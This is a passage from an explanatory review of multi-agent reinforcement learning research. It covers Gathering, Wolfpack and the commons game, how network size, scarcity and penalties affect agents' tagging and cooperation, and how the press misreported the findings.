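In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third player, the prey, around a grid with obstacles. A wolf captures the prey by touching it, and every wolf within a set distance of the prey at that moment, the capture radius, gets a reward. A wolf that captures the prey alone gets r_lone, and if both wolves are close enough, each gets r_team. The reasoning is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it. The paper describes the reward as proportional to the number of wolves present, which would fix r_team at twice r_lone, but the researchers varied the ratio.

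An agent defects in Wolfpack by capturing the prey without its partner. The partner misses a reward but isn't attacked, so only Gathering can show whether larger networks make agents more aggressive. Wolfpack can still show whether larger networks help agents cooperate.

A wolf may be tempted to hunt alone because waiting for its partner takes time. In a hypothetical example, a wolf reaches the prey after 20 steps and its partner would arrive 10 steps later. A wolf that captures at once earns r_lone every 20 steps, and one that waits earns r_team every 30. Waiting yields more reward per step if r_team is more than 1.5 times r_lone, provided the prey doesn't escape in the meantime.

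The researchers measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves per capture. With two wolves, this is the share of captures that a wolf made alone. If both wolves are present at 70 captures out of 100, the average is 1.7 and the score is 0.3. The score doesn't depend on how many captures the wolves make, so a pair that makes one joint capture in an episode looks as cooperative as a pair that makes fifty.

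Wolves made more joint captures when the group reward was higher and when the capture radius was larger. The effect of radius is partly built into the measure, because a larger radius includes more wolves that just happen to be nearby. The comparison of network sizes doesn't have this problem if the radius stayed the same, but some joint captures will still be uncoordinated, because two wolves that are both good at chasing the same prey will sometimes arrive together without either taking account of the other.

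Some of the cooperation was clearly more than that, since Leibo and colleagues observed two ways of hunting together. In one, the wolves found each other and then moved towards the prey as a pair. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

The researchers calculated payoff matrices for Wolfpack in the same way as for Gathering. They took cooperators from environments with a large capture radius and group reward, and defectors from environments where both were small. Depending on the settings, the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Both Gathering and Wolfpack therefore contained Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet larger networks had opposite effects in them, which a researcher would not have expected from the matrices.

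### Which behaviour is harder to learn?

Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the difficulty of the behaviour. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to aim at a target that may move between the two shots. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only needs to reach the prey, whereas a wolf that hunts with a partner has to adjust to where the partner is. A larger network can represent more complicated policies, so it makes the harder behaviour more likely, which is attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

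The same could be true of other situations. The paper's example is a narrow corridor, where one person may have to stand aside to let a partner through. In another situation, defecting may require coordination, such as blocking a rival's way. According to Leibo and colleagues, changing the payoffs in a matrix can't reproduce the effect of one behaviour being harder to learn than the other.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no independent measure of difficulty. The researchers judged difficulty from what each behaviour involves, and they present this judgement as an explanation of the results, not as a prediction made in advance. The paper notes that the most efficient peaceful policies in Gathering may also need coordination, to stop both agents from going for the same apple. If larger networks had made agents more peaceful, the researchers could have used this to explain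 that result.

Researchers could measure difficulty by training agents on each skill separately. They could reward an agent for tagging a rival that follows a fixed script, find the smallest network that learns to do it reliably, and then do the same for collecting apples with no rival present. If 16 units were enough for collecting apples but tagging required 64, the difficulty explanation would predict that firing increases between those sizes and levels off above 64. An experiment with only two sizes can't test this, because it can't distinguish a steady increase from one that levels off or reverses.

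Two games are also a small sample. If the effect in each game had been equally likely to go in either direction, an explanation that predicted both directions in advance would still have been right by chance one time in four. Gathering and Wolfpack also differ in many ways besides the difficulty of cooperating. A better comparison would change the difficulty within one game, for instance by giving agents in Gathering a wider beam. Agents would probably fire more overall if aiming were easier, since an attack would take less time away from collecting apples. But if the explanation is right, the gap between small and large networks should shrink.

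Difficulty could also matter by affecting how fast agents learn. Training tended to raise firing rates in Gathering, so if larger networks learned faster, they would look more aggressive than small ones after the same number of steps. This could happen even if the small networks would eventually catch up. Training the small networks for longer would test this.

Another possibility is that an agent with a larger network fired more because its rival had one too. The paper's text doesn't specify whether both agents in a pair had networks of the same size. If they did, an agent with a larger network faced a rival that aimed better, which gave it more reason to shoot back. Pairing a large network with a small one would separate the effect of an agent's own ability from the effect of facing a more dangerous rival.

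### More experience reduced defection

Agents that stored more experience during training defected less in both games, which is evidence against a simple link between learning resources and aggression. Each agent learned from random samples of a store of recent transitions. A transition consists of an observation, the agent's action, the reward that followed and the next observation. New transitions gradually replaced the oldest ones. The default store held 100,000 transitions, or about 100 episodes, and the larger store held 1,000,000, or about 1,000 episodes.

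| | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Harder behaviour, according to the paper | Tagging the rival | Hunting together |
| Effect of a larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| Effect of a larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |

Leibo and colleagues say a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other agent's policy. In Wolfpack, this helps the wolves learn to coordinate. In Gathering, it helps agents learn both to dodge and to aim, but the researchers think it helps more with dodging. If rivals dodge well, an agent that keeps missing may do better to go back to collecting apples.

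This reasoning holds only if aiming depends mainly on the size of the network and dodging mainly on the amount of experience. Both may be true. If so, a larger network should increase the share of shots that hit and a larger store of experience should reduce it, but the paper's text reports no hit rates. Hit rates would also help to interpret the measure of aggression. An agent with an evasive rival might need more shots for each successful tag, so the lower firing rate suggests that agents with more experience attempted fewer attacks and didn't just miss more often.

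A larger store might also have reduced firing by slowing the agents' learning. It contains older examples of the rival's behaviour, so an agent that learns from it may take longer to respond to changes, and agents in Gathering usually fired less when they had made less progress in training. But even the larger store covered only 2.5% of the 40 million training steps in the main Gathering experiment. Slower learning also wouldn't explain the results well in Wolfpack, where agents with the larger store cooperated more even though cooperation was supposedly harder to learn.

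### Evidence from later experiments

No published replication appears to vary network size in Gathering or Wolfpack with a newer learning algorithm. One may exist in the appendix of a paper on another subject, because researchers often tune network size before the main experiment. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, tested 32, 64 and 128 units per layer and one to three hidden layers. The aim was good performance with a reasonable amount of computation, and the paper doesn't report how size affected cooperation. Significantly deeper networks performed worse, so adding layers doesn't necessarily make an agent more capable.

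The closest later comparison is in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), which used networks of 64 and 128 nodes in a different game, with populations whose members could punish each other. The smaller networks gave less consistent results, with a much wider 95% confidence interval for the level of cooperation, so the researchers chose 128 nodes. They weren't testing whether network size affects aggression. But if small networks were similarly inconsistent in Gathering, a comparison based on a few training runs could show a gap between small and large networks by chance. Leibo and colleagues don't state how many runs they used for their 2017 comparison.

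Hunting together doesn't seem to require a very large network. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, researchers trained groups of up to three predators, varying their speed relative to the prey and whether they shared the reward. Each network had two layers of 64 units, followed by two branches with a layer of 32 units each. In a public review, one reviewer wrote that the researchers had shown cooperation with little more than basic reinforcement learning. But the researchers used one network design throughout, so their study can't show whether a smaller network would have failed.

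Some researchers now study the effects of capability in language models instead, as in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Such experiments can penalize size directly. In the standard setting of *The Energy Society* (2026), the largest model uses up one and a half times as much energy per token as the smallest ones. Gathering had no penalty for a larger network.

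### How DeepMind and the press described the result

Leibo and colleagues say in their paper that a larger network increased an agent's tendency to defect in Gathering. They go further in their plain-language account, saying that more capable agents tried to tag their rivals more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". According to a description of the accompanying graph, the large network was also consistently more aggressive than the small one.

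If agents with larger networks attacked more even where apples were most plentiful, the difficulty explanation doesn't easily explain it. Attacking brings no benefit there, so better aim shouldn't make an agent attack more. The gap between the networks may have been tiny on the richest maps, or the larger networks may have fired more there for a reason unrelated to collecting apples.

Several news reports equated a larger network with a smarter AI. SiliconANGLE (2017) wrote that a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive, though it later described the opposite result in Wolfpack. Quartz began its report by saying that more intelligent networks became aggressive more quickly. The HuffPost UK article *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* began with warnings about an existential threat from AI.

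Calling the agents with larger networks "smarter" is questionable. The researchers added units to the network, but they don't report in the paper's text whether these agents collected more apples. The agents may have collected fewer, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that both learned to attack could end up worse off than two with smaller networks that never learned to aim.

In the ScienceAlert article *Google's New AI Has Learned to Become "Highly Aggressive" in Stressful Situations*, Crew (2017) wrote that larger networks made DeepMind's AI far more willing to sabotage its opponent. Crew also claimed that the AI became aggressive when it felt it was about to lose. However, the agents had no memory and saw only the nearby part of the grid, so they apparently could not tell who was ahead.

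Agents with small networks also fired more as apples became scarcer, contrary to the ScienceAlert article's claim that aggression appeared only when the researchers tested more complex networks. OODA Loop included that claim when it republished part of the article, but left out the coverage of Wolfpack, which appears in a copy published by Proto Thema.

IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* made the opposite omission, reporting that smarter agents cooperated more in Wolfpack but leaving out that larger networks led to more firing in Gathering. KDnuggets' *Greed, Fear, Game Theory and Deep Learning* (2017) mentioned both games but got the Wolfpack result wrong, saying that agents with complex strategies didn't necessarily cooperate more.

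Other coverage was more accurate. New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* reported the opposite effects in the two games, despite its headline. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* did too, and explained that agents with less capacity tended to just collect apples because aiming is complicated. It said aiming involves tracking the other agent's movement, which is only partly right, because each agent acted on a single image that showed where its rival was but not which way it was moving.

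Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiments, and that people who don't want AI agents to shoot shouldn't give them guns. This is a reasonable reply to anyone surprised that the agents used their beams. But every agent in the published Gathering runs had the same beam, so the beam alone can't explain why agents with larger networks used it more.

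## What happens when the attack is removed, or given to only one agent?

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained groups of twelve agents in what they call the commons game, where agents collect apples and can attack each other with a beam. Removing the beam stopped the attacks, but the apples ran out sooner. When only one agent had the beam, it guarded part of the map and collected more apples than its unarmed rivals.

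A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, is one that people can't easily stop each other from using and that shrinks as they use it. In Gathering, apples grow back on a timer no matter how many the agents eat, but in the commons game, agents can destroy the supply by eating too much.

### The rules and the four measures

The twelve agents share a large open map, and each apple is worth one point. The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many uneaten apples lie within two squares of its place:

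| Uneaten apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait at that density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Eating an apple can slow the regrowth around it, and an emptied patch stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The researchers designed the map so that one agent couldn't empty it alone, but several could fairly easily.

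The beam is five squares wide, and a single hit takes an agent out of the game for 25 steps. Tagging is therefore easier than in Gathering, where it takes two hits. Neither agent gains or loses points directly from a hit, so an attacker gives up only the time it spends chasing and aiming. The learning method, default network size and discount factor are the same as in Gathering.

Perolat and colleagues followed each group with four measures:

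- **Efficiency** is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality** is 1 if every agent collects the same number of apples. If one agent of twelve collects them all, it is about 0.08.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a lower figure means that agents did most of their eating early.
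- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step, which is 12 if nobody tags anybody.

Peace is a better measure of attacks than the firing rate in Gathering, because shots that hit nobody don't affect it. If peace is 9, an average of three agents are out at any moment, which takes about 120 hits per episode. Sustainability scores need more careful interpretation, because a group that collects apples at regular intervals gets the same score whether it collects ten or a thousand.

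### Three phases of training

At the start of training, agents move at random and eat whatever apples they walk over. They eat so slowly that apples stay plentiful, and the group collects nearly as many as it ever will. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, a phase the researchers call naivety, agents learn to head for the densest patches. They also stop tagging because they find no benefit in it, so peace rises.

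Peace might have risen somewhat anyway, because agents fired fewer random shots as training went on. But they didn't learn to fire deliberately in this phase either.

The second phase, tragedy, begins when the agents collect apples so efficiently that the patches no longer have time to recover. At its worst, the map is bare about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collects less than half as many apples as when its members moved at random. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports the same decline in a version of the game, usually called Harvest. Selfish agents did well early in training, then earned less as they became more efficient and exhausted the apples sooner.

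From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, the harvest recovers. Agents first learn to tag a rival when apples are very scarce and eat the apples it would have taken. They gradually learn to tag when apples are more plentiful too. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climb to slightly above their original levels.

The harvest improves because agents in time-out can't eat. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this could work. Suppose the map starts with 200 apples and grows one more per step until it is bare, and each agent in play collects 0.15 apples per step:

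| | Nobody tags | Six agents in time-out on average |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 12 | 6 |
| Apples collected per step while they last | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Step at which the apples run out | 250 | Never |
| Sustainability | 125 | 500 |
| Apples collected in the episode | 450 | 900 |

Tagging doubles the harvest here, even though the average agent spends half the episode out of the game. No agent has to leave an apple uneaten for the group's sake, so Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes the recovery to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint.

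The recovery doesn't always happen. Wu trained ten agents with a beam in a recreation of Harvest, using the same type of learning algorithm, and averaged the results over ten runs. The agents collected about 67 apples each at their early peak and about 50 later on, while their sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no later recovery, although training continued past 5,000 episodes. Perolat and colleagues describe mature behaviour after 3,900. The two games differ in the number of agents, the map and how far agents can see, any of which might explain the different outcome. Tagging can save the apples only if it keeps enough agents out of play, and the rules don't guarantee that selfish agents will learn to tag the right amount.

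### Training without the beam

To see what tagging contributed, Perolat and colleagues trained agents on the same open map with the beam disabled. Peace stayed at its maximum throughout, but final sustainability was considerably lower than with the beam, and agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

Without the beam, the agents' interests conflicted as much as before, but they could compete only by collecting apples faster. Each apple an agent takes from a sparse patch reduces what everyone can collect later, so agents without the beam still harm each other.

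Penalizing the attack has not led agents to harvest sustainably in this game either. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, includes "pacifist" agents that learned never to fire their beam because training penalized it heavily, and they harvest unsustainably. The collection also includes agents that trained among frequent attackers and are quick to fire. They harvest unsustainably too, so readiness to fire is not enough to protect the apples.

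The comparison doesn't show whether it matters which agents get tagged. If the benefit comes only from having fewer agents consuming the resource, removing agents at random for 25 steps at a time would work as well as letting them shoot each other. Training six unarmed agents on the same map would be another simple test. Neither experiment is in the paper. One of its peer reviewers also asked how many training runs were averaged to produce the curves, and the published version doesn't give a number, so it is hard to judge how much the apparently large difference in sustainability varied between runs.

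Disabling the beam had a better effect in a game without overharvesting. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) trained 24 agents to eat berries of five colours. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. But subgroups prefer different colours, and agents can use a beam to remove each other for 200 steps. When the researchers disabled the beam, the group settled on a common colour more thoroughly.

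The difference makes sense given how each game produces food. In the commons game, time-outs help because an agent in time-out can't overharvest. In the berry game, eating doesn't damage future growth, and an agent in time-out can't help plant. So whether a group benefits from removing the attack depends on whether it has too many harvesters or too few workers.

### One agent with a beam

An agent that has a patch to itself has good reason to look after it. Perolat and colleagues first confirmed this by training an agent alone on a small map, where it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. An agent with rivals has less reason to leave apples unharvested, because the rivals may take them.

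Suppose a patch has one apple left and six empty places close enough for that apple to help them regrow. Under the game's rules, each empty place has a 1% chance of producing an apple on each step, so the first new apple takes about 17 steps on average. An agent that has the patch to itself can wait and harvest once the patch is recovering. But if a rival has a 10% chance on each step of arriving and eating the last apple, the chance that a new apple grows first is only about 38%, which makes eating the last apple immediately much more attractive.

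To find out whether an agent could create this kind of security for itself, the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to control a territory by tagging others that entered it. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents did, kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more per episode. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples in the rest of the map, which was most of it. This pattern appeared in several training runs with different random starting points.

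The armed agent learned to keep its rivals out of one area, although it could have followed them around the map and tagged as many as possible. This fits its incentives, since going far from its own apples to chase a rival would leave it less time to collect and mostly benefit the other unarmed agents.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having a weapon, because the armed agent was also the only one that nobody could tag. It could leave apples in a patch without the risk that a rival would remove it from the game for 25 steps and eat them. A less extreme inequality would help separate the two advantages. *Fairness over Equality* uses such a version of Harvest, in which all ten agents can tag each other but five have a wider beam.

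Holding a territory does not always require shooting, either. The programs in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* divided their map peacefully, but they were written to benefit the whole group. The agents in the commons game had no shared goal and no way to make an agreement, so an agent could keep a patch to itself only by removing any other agent that entered it.

### Walls and inequality

In the runs where everyone had a beam, the shape of the map affected who benefited. Perolat and colleagues built four maps for this test:

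- one with four walled regions, each with a single entrance
- one with the same walls but more closely packed apples in one region, so that they regrew faster there
- one with two extra entrances to each region
- one with no interior walls

An agent can defend a region with one entrance by covering that entrance with its beam. Agents' harvests were much more unequal on the maps where this was possible. Except for the map with the richer region, all the maps had the same number of apples in the same arrangement, so the initial supply can't explain why harvests were more unequal on some of these maps than on others.

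The researchers then checked whether the same agent stayed ahead. In each run, they picked the agent that had collected the most in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its later results. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, early success brought no lasting advantage. On the basic single-entrance map, the first agent to learn to exclude the others collected far more for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. On the map with a richer region, the others never caught up.

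Walls may also increase attacks. When Köster and colleagues divided the map of their berry game into four quadrants joined in the middle, agents tagged each other more. The walls made it harder to escape a beam and forced agents to compete for nearby berries. The rule for how berries ripen hadn't changed, so the increase is evidence that agents respond to how easily they can corner a rival or keep it out, as well as to the amount of food.

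*Melting Pot 2.0* turns the single-entrance room into a standard test and notes that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they have first learned to keep others out. Taking turns in the room could produce as many apples with less inequality, but the researchers had never seen agents learn this spontaneously. In another version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to defend it together and trust each other not to overharvest.

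### When tagging pays for one agent but not for the group

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare tagging with not tagging. For each possible number of non-taggers, it plots the average harvest of taggers, non-taggers and all agents. If the taggers' line is higher at every point, an agent does better by tagging, no matter what the others do.

After 3,000 episodes in the commons game, the only stable outcome was for all twelve agents to tag, because an agent that stopped would have collected less. But the average harvest was highest when only about half of them tagged. Perolat and colleagues put the number at five, while a reviewer thought it was six.

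The group needs some tagging, because without taggers nobody reduces the harvesting of apples. But individual incentives lead to too much of it. With twelve taggers, agents spend more time aiming and in time-out than is needed to protect the apples. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players' joint payoff is highest when neither attacks.

The diagram looked different early in training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger reduced the harvest of all the other agents, whether they tagged or not. Even so, agents were learning not to tag during this phase. A plausible interpretation is that tagging took up the attacker's own time but left more apples for everyone else, so selfish agents had no reason to keep doing it.

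By 3,000 episodes, an agent's decision to stop tagging had mixed effects on the others. When more than five agents were already not tagging, it helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. The taggers presumably benefited from having one fewer rival that could tag them, while the non-taggers had to share the unprotected part of the map with one more agent that was always free to eat.

The paper's appendix also has Schelling diagrams for groups that mix two kinds of agent. One mixes agents with large networks (two hidden layers of 32 units) and agents with small ones (one hidden layer of five). The diagrams show how much each kind of agent collected, not how often it tagged, so they don't show whether larger networks make agents more aggressive.

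### Is tagging that protects the apples aggression?

Tagging counts as aggressive under the definition used for Gathering, which depends only on how often an agent fires. But an agent that scores high in the commons game may be protecting a patch of apples from overharvesting. Some researchers describe tagging this way. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that in the version with walled rooms, one group of players collects apples and another prevents overharvesting.

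Others make the label depend on the target. *Fairness over Equality* treats tagging as defection only if the victim wasn't itself defecting, for example by eating the last apples in an area. Wu treats firing at an agent in good standing as antisocial but doesn't penalize firing at one with a bad reputation. By contrast, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* defines cooperation in a two-agent Harvest as not stunning the other agent and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow. The resulting payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the definition combines peacefulness with restraint in harvesting. These didn't occur together in the commons game, where peaceful agents overharvested and an armed one conserved its patch.

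Wu measured whether agents direct their fire at those who overharvest by calculating the share of taggings that hit agents with a negative reputation. Agents got a negative reputation by eating the last apples in view, being near bare ground or firing at others in good standing. The share was lowest among agents trained only to collect apples, and higher among agents that could see each other's reputations and received extra reward for having a good one. Ordinary selfish agents therefore don't seem to have been very selective about whom they tagged.

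"Exclusion" describes what happened in the mature phase better than "punishment" does. The agents received no reward for the survival of the apples itself, and they learned to tag because it left more for them to eat. "Exclusion" covers both the agent defending a doorway and the agent removing a competitor from open ground. It also avoids implying that the victim deserved it. The eleven unarmed agents lost access to the best-kept part of the map whether or not they would have harvested it carefully.

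Exclusion also isn't the only way to conserve apples. With reputations, Wu's agents collected more than 110 apples each, over twice as many as the selfish agents eventually did, and tagged each other less. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a beam only moves its target to a random place on the map, so it can't reduce the number of harvesters. Those agents still kept a stable stock of apples until the end of each episode. Tagging conserved apples in the commons game when agents pursued only their own harvest, but agents with different rewards could conserve them more peacefully.

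### Scarcity as a cause of tagging

The order of events in the commons game supports the idea that scarcity is a cause of aggression. Agents with a working beam stopped using it while apples were plentiful and started again after they had stripped the map. They also began in the barest conditions. The agents created this scarcity themselves by learning to harvest well, whereas in Gathering the researchers made apples scarce by changing a setting.

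The berry game provides similar evidence. When Köster and colleagues started agents on a map where every berry was already the same colour, berries ripened as fast as the rules allowed and agents never tagged each other, even though subgroups preferred different colours. Agents tagged more when they started with five colours. Berries ripened more slowly in that case, but the subgroups also had to compete over which colour to plant, so scarcity wasn't the only difference. When all the agents preferred the same colour, they tagged less from the same starting point.

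The later tagging in the commons game is harder to explain by scarcity alone, because agents kept tagging as apples became more plentiful. The incentives may explain this. In the simple model of Gathering, an attacker gains nothing by removing a rival when there is enough for both. In the commons game, a rival in a full patch also slows its future regrowth, so an agent may gain by removing the rival well before apples run short, because this would prevent a later shortage.

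Training could also be responsible. An agent that has learned to fire at any rival on bare ground may do the same in a full patch because its network responds similarly to both images. The first phase may also have been peaceful partly because the agents hadn't yet learned to collect apples well enough to profit from a rival's absence. Comparing the phases can't separate these explanations, since the agents' skill and the state of the map changed together.

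To separate the effects of current scarcity and earlier training, researchers could move agents from the mature phase to a map where apples grow back quickly however many the agents eat. If the agents kept tagging at first but stopped after further training, those first attacks would look like a habit carried over from scarcity. Researchers could also train new agents from the start on a nearly bare map. If scarcity is enough to produce tagging, these agents should learn it without first going through a peaceful phase.

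## Do agents attack less when attacking costs them something?

A large enough penalty stops agents from attacking. *Melting Pot 2.0* trained pacifist agents with a heavy penalty for firing, and they learned never to fire. But no published experiment appears to raise the penalty step by step in a game where agents attack each other over resources. Most experiments that penalize agents for harming another agent study punishment, which can benefit a group by making free-riding less attractive. In some of those experiments, the penalty deterred agents from punishing at all.

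This section considers a direct penalty, meaning points that an agent loses by attacking. The penalty is the same on rich and bare maps, unlike the value of the time an attacker spends aiming.

### How large would the charge have to be?

The illustrative model of Gathering gives a rough idea. With a 25-step time-out, an agent that tags a peaceful rival gains or loses this many apples, depending on the charge for each successful tag:

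| Apples per step (L) | No charge | Charge of 1 | Charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.4 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

A charge of 1 apple makes attacking a net loss only on the richest of these maps, where attacking gained little even without the charge. Longer time-outs also require a larger charge to deter attacks. At L = 0.4, a 100-step time-out makes a tag worth 19 apples, so a charge of 3 would hardly matter.

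A charge for tagging can remove the reason to strike first without removing the reason to strike back. At L = 0.8, an agent facing an aggressive rival collects 12.5 apples over 60 steps if it fights back and 4 if it doesn't. Fighting back takes one successful tag, so it remains worthwhile until the charge exceeds 8.5 apples. Any charge between 0.5 and 8.5 apples would turn this Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where agents that had already learned to fight would have no reason to stop, even though peaceful agents would have no reason to attack.

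It also matters whether agents lose points for shots that miss. An untrained agent in Gathering fires about 125 times in an episode without time-outs. If it lost a point for every shot, it would probably learn to stop firing before it discovered that a successful tag could help it. Aggression would then fall even on maps where attacking would have increased the agent's total reward. A penalty for hits alone interferes less with this discovery because the agent loses nothing when it misses.

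### Attack or punishment?

An agent attacks for gain when it removes a rival to take what the rival would have collected. It punishes when it harms another agent for something that agent did, such as free-riding. Punishment can benefit the whole group if the target changes its behaviour. Agents can use the same beam for both, so you can't tell the two apart by counting shots.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a three-colour version of the berry game and a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. In both games, agents had to agree on what to plant or clean, and could leave the work to others. One hit from the beam froze its target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the target for another 25 steps and took 10 points from it. Agents could use the beam against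 free-riders, but also to get a rival away from food.

Some of the agents received extra reward for zapping the kinds of agents that their group usually zapped, and lost reward for zapping others. Groups of these agents earned more reward than groups of ordinary agents, though they fired about as often in the berry game and more often in Cleanup. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents had changed how they used the beam. In the berry game, for example, an agent became more likely to be zapped for free-riding than for planting the group's main colour. Measuring aggression only by the number of shots would miss this change.

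### A cheap fine in Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained five agents in Harvest and Cleanup, where each agent could give up 1 point to fine another 50. A selfish agent has little to gain from this, because the target stays on the map and nobody receives the 50 points. The agent that imposes the fine benefits only if the target learns to keep its distance or behave better.

Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The paper doesn't report how many fines they gave, so it is unclear whether they fined each other less than they would have tagged each other with a time-out beam. Even a count would not isolate the effect of making attackers lose reward, because replacing a time-out with a fine also changes the harm to the target and takes away the attacker's time alone with the apples.

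A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that, even without a penalty, selfish agents don't harm others when they gain nothing from it. Two players were in separate rooms, and the one with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed the other's uncollected apples but gave the player pressing it none. Selfish agents didn't press the button, as the researchers had predicted, but agents averse to falling behind did.

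Hughes and colleagues created this aversion by adding two terms to each agent's reward, following a model from behavioural economics. For a group of N agents, the model is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over all other agents j. The first deduction grows as others get ahead, which the researchers compare to envy. The second grows as the agent gets ahead, which they compare to guilt. Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so the deductions compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The strongest results came from α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt.

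With these values, an envious agent can easily gain more from fining a rival than the 1 point it gives up. Suppose the agent is 4 points behind one rival and well ahead of the other three. It loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points on every step. If it fines the rival, it loses 1 point once and stops this repeated loss until the rival gets ahead again.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. An agent that overharvests gets ahead quickly, so the envious agent targets it at about the time it does the damage, without following any rule about conserving apples. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop.

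However, the group lost a great deal to fines. Each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, so a group can harvest far more apples and still keep much less than it picked. The envious agent lost only 1 of those 51 points, so its own loss did nothing to limit the group's.

Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine can make free-riding less attractive but doesn't lead an agent to discover that cleaning produces apples. Guilt worked better, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. In groups of five guilt-averse agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, without the losses to fines seen in Harvest.

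These experiments show that losing a little reward for attacking doesn't stop agents with a strong enough motive to harm others. But Hughes and colleagues never varied how much reward an agent lost by fining another, so they can't show how much a larger loss would have reduced fining.

### When punishing a defector doesn't pay

Dasgupta and Musolesi compared two net prices in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner. In third-party punishment, an agent that wasn't part of the pair decides. Punishing always cost 10 points and took 3 from the target, but punishers got some or all of their points back if the target had just defected:

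| Change in points | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher, if the target defected | −3 | +2 |
| Punisher, if the target cooperated | −10 | −10 |
| Target | −3 | −3 |

Under Scheme 1, no population learned to punish and all ended up defecting, while under Scheme 2 all learned to cooperate. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times and found this difference for direct punishment, third-party punishment and the two combined.

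Scheme 1 creates a second-order free-rider problem. Everyone gains if somebody punishes defectors, but each agent does better by leaving the punishing to others. Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped that reputation would solve this problem, but its benefits didn't make up for the 3 points an agent lost by punishing. Punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and in some versions agents chose their partners by reputation, so a good reputation could bring more games with better partners.

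Scheme 2 rewards agents for punishing instead of only lowering the cost. The comparison therefore shows that agents punish defectors when doing so immediately raises their reward and don't when it costs 3 points. It doesn't show what they would do if punishing cost half a point. Agents could see whether each player had just cooperated or defected, but they had to learn from their rewards whom to punish.

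In the same experiment, agents lost the full 10 points for punishing a cooperator under both schemes. With direct punishment under Scheme 2, agents punished many cooperators early in training, but by about episode 265 of 2,000 they had learned to punish only defectors. The penalty, together with the reward for punishing defectors, apparently suppressed attacks on cooperators.

With third-party punishment, some agents kept punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly that agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. Random exploration may also have played a part, but it can't easily explain the difference between third-party and direct punishment, because in both cases the network that decided on punishments still acted at random 20% of the time at the end of training.

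Mistakenly punishing a cooperator destroys 13 points in total. Populations that combined both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because each interaction gave agents two opportunities to punish. Direct punishment with partner choice produced slightly less cooperation but the highest total reward.

### Gradually changing the price

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied both the cost of punishing and the penalty for being punished. They placed 10,000 learning players on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point. In every round, each cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to it.

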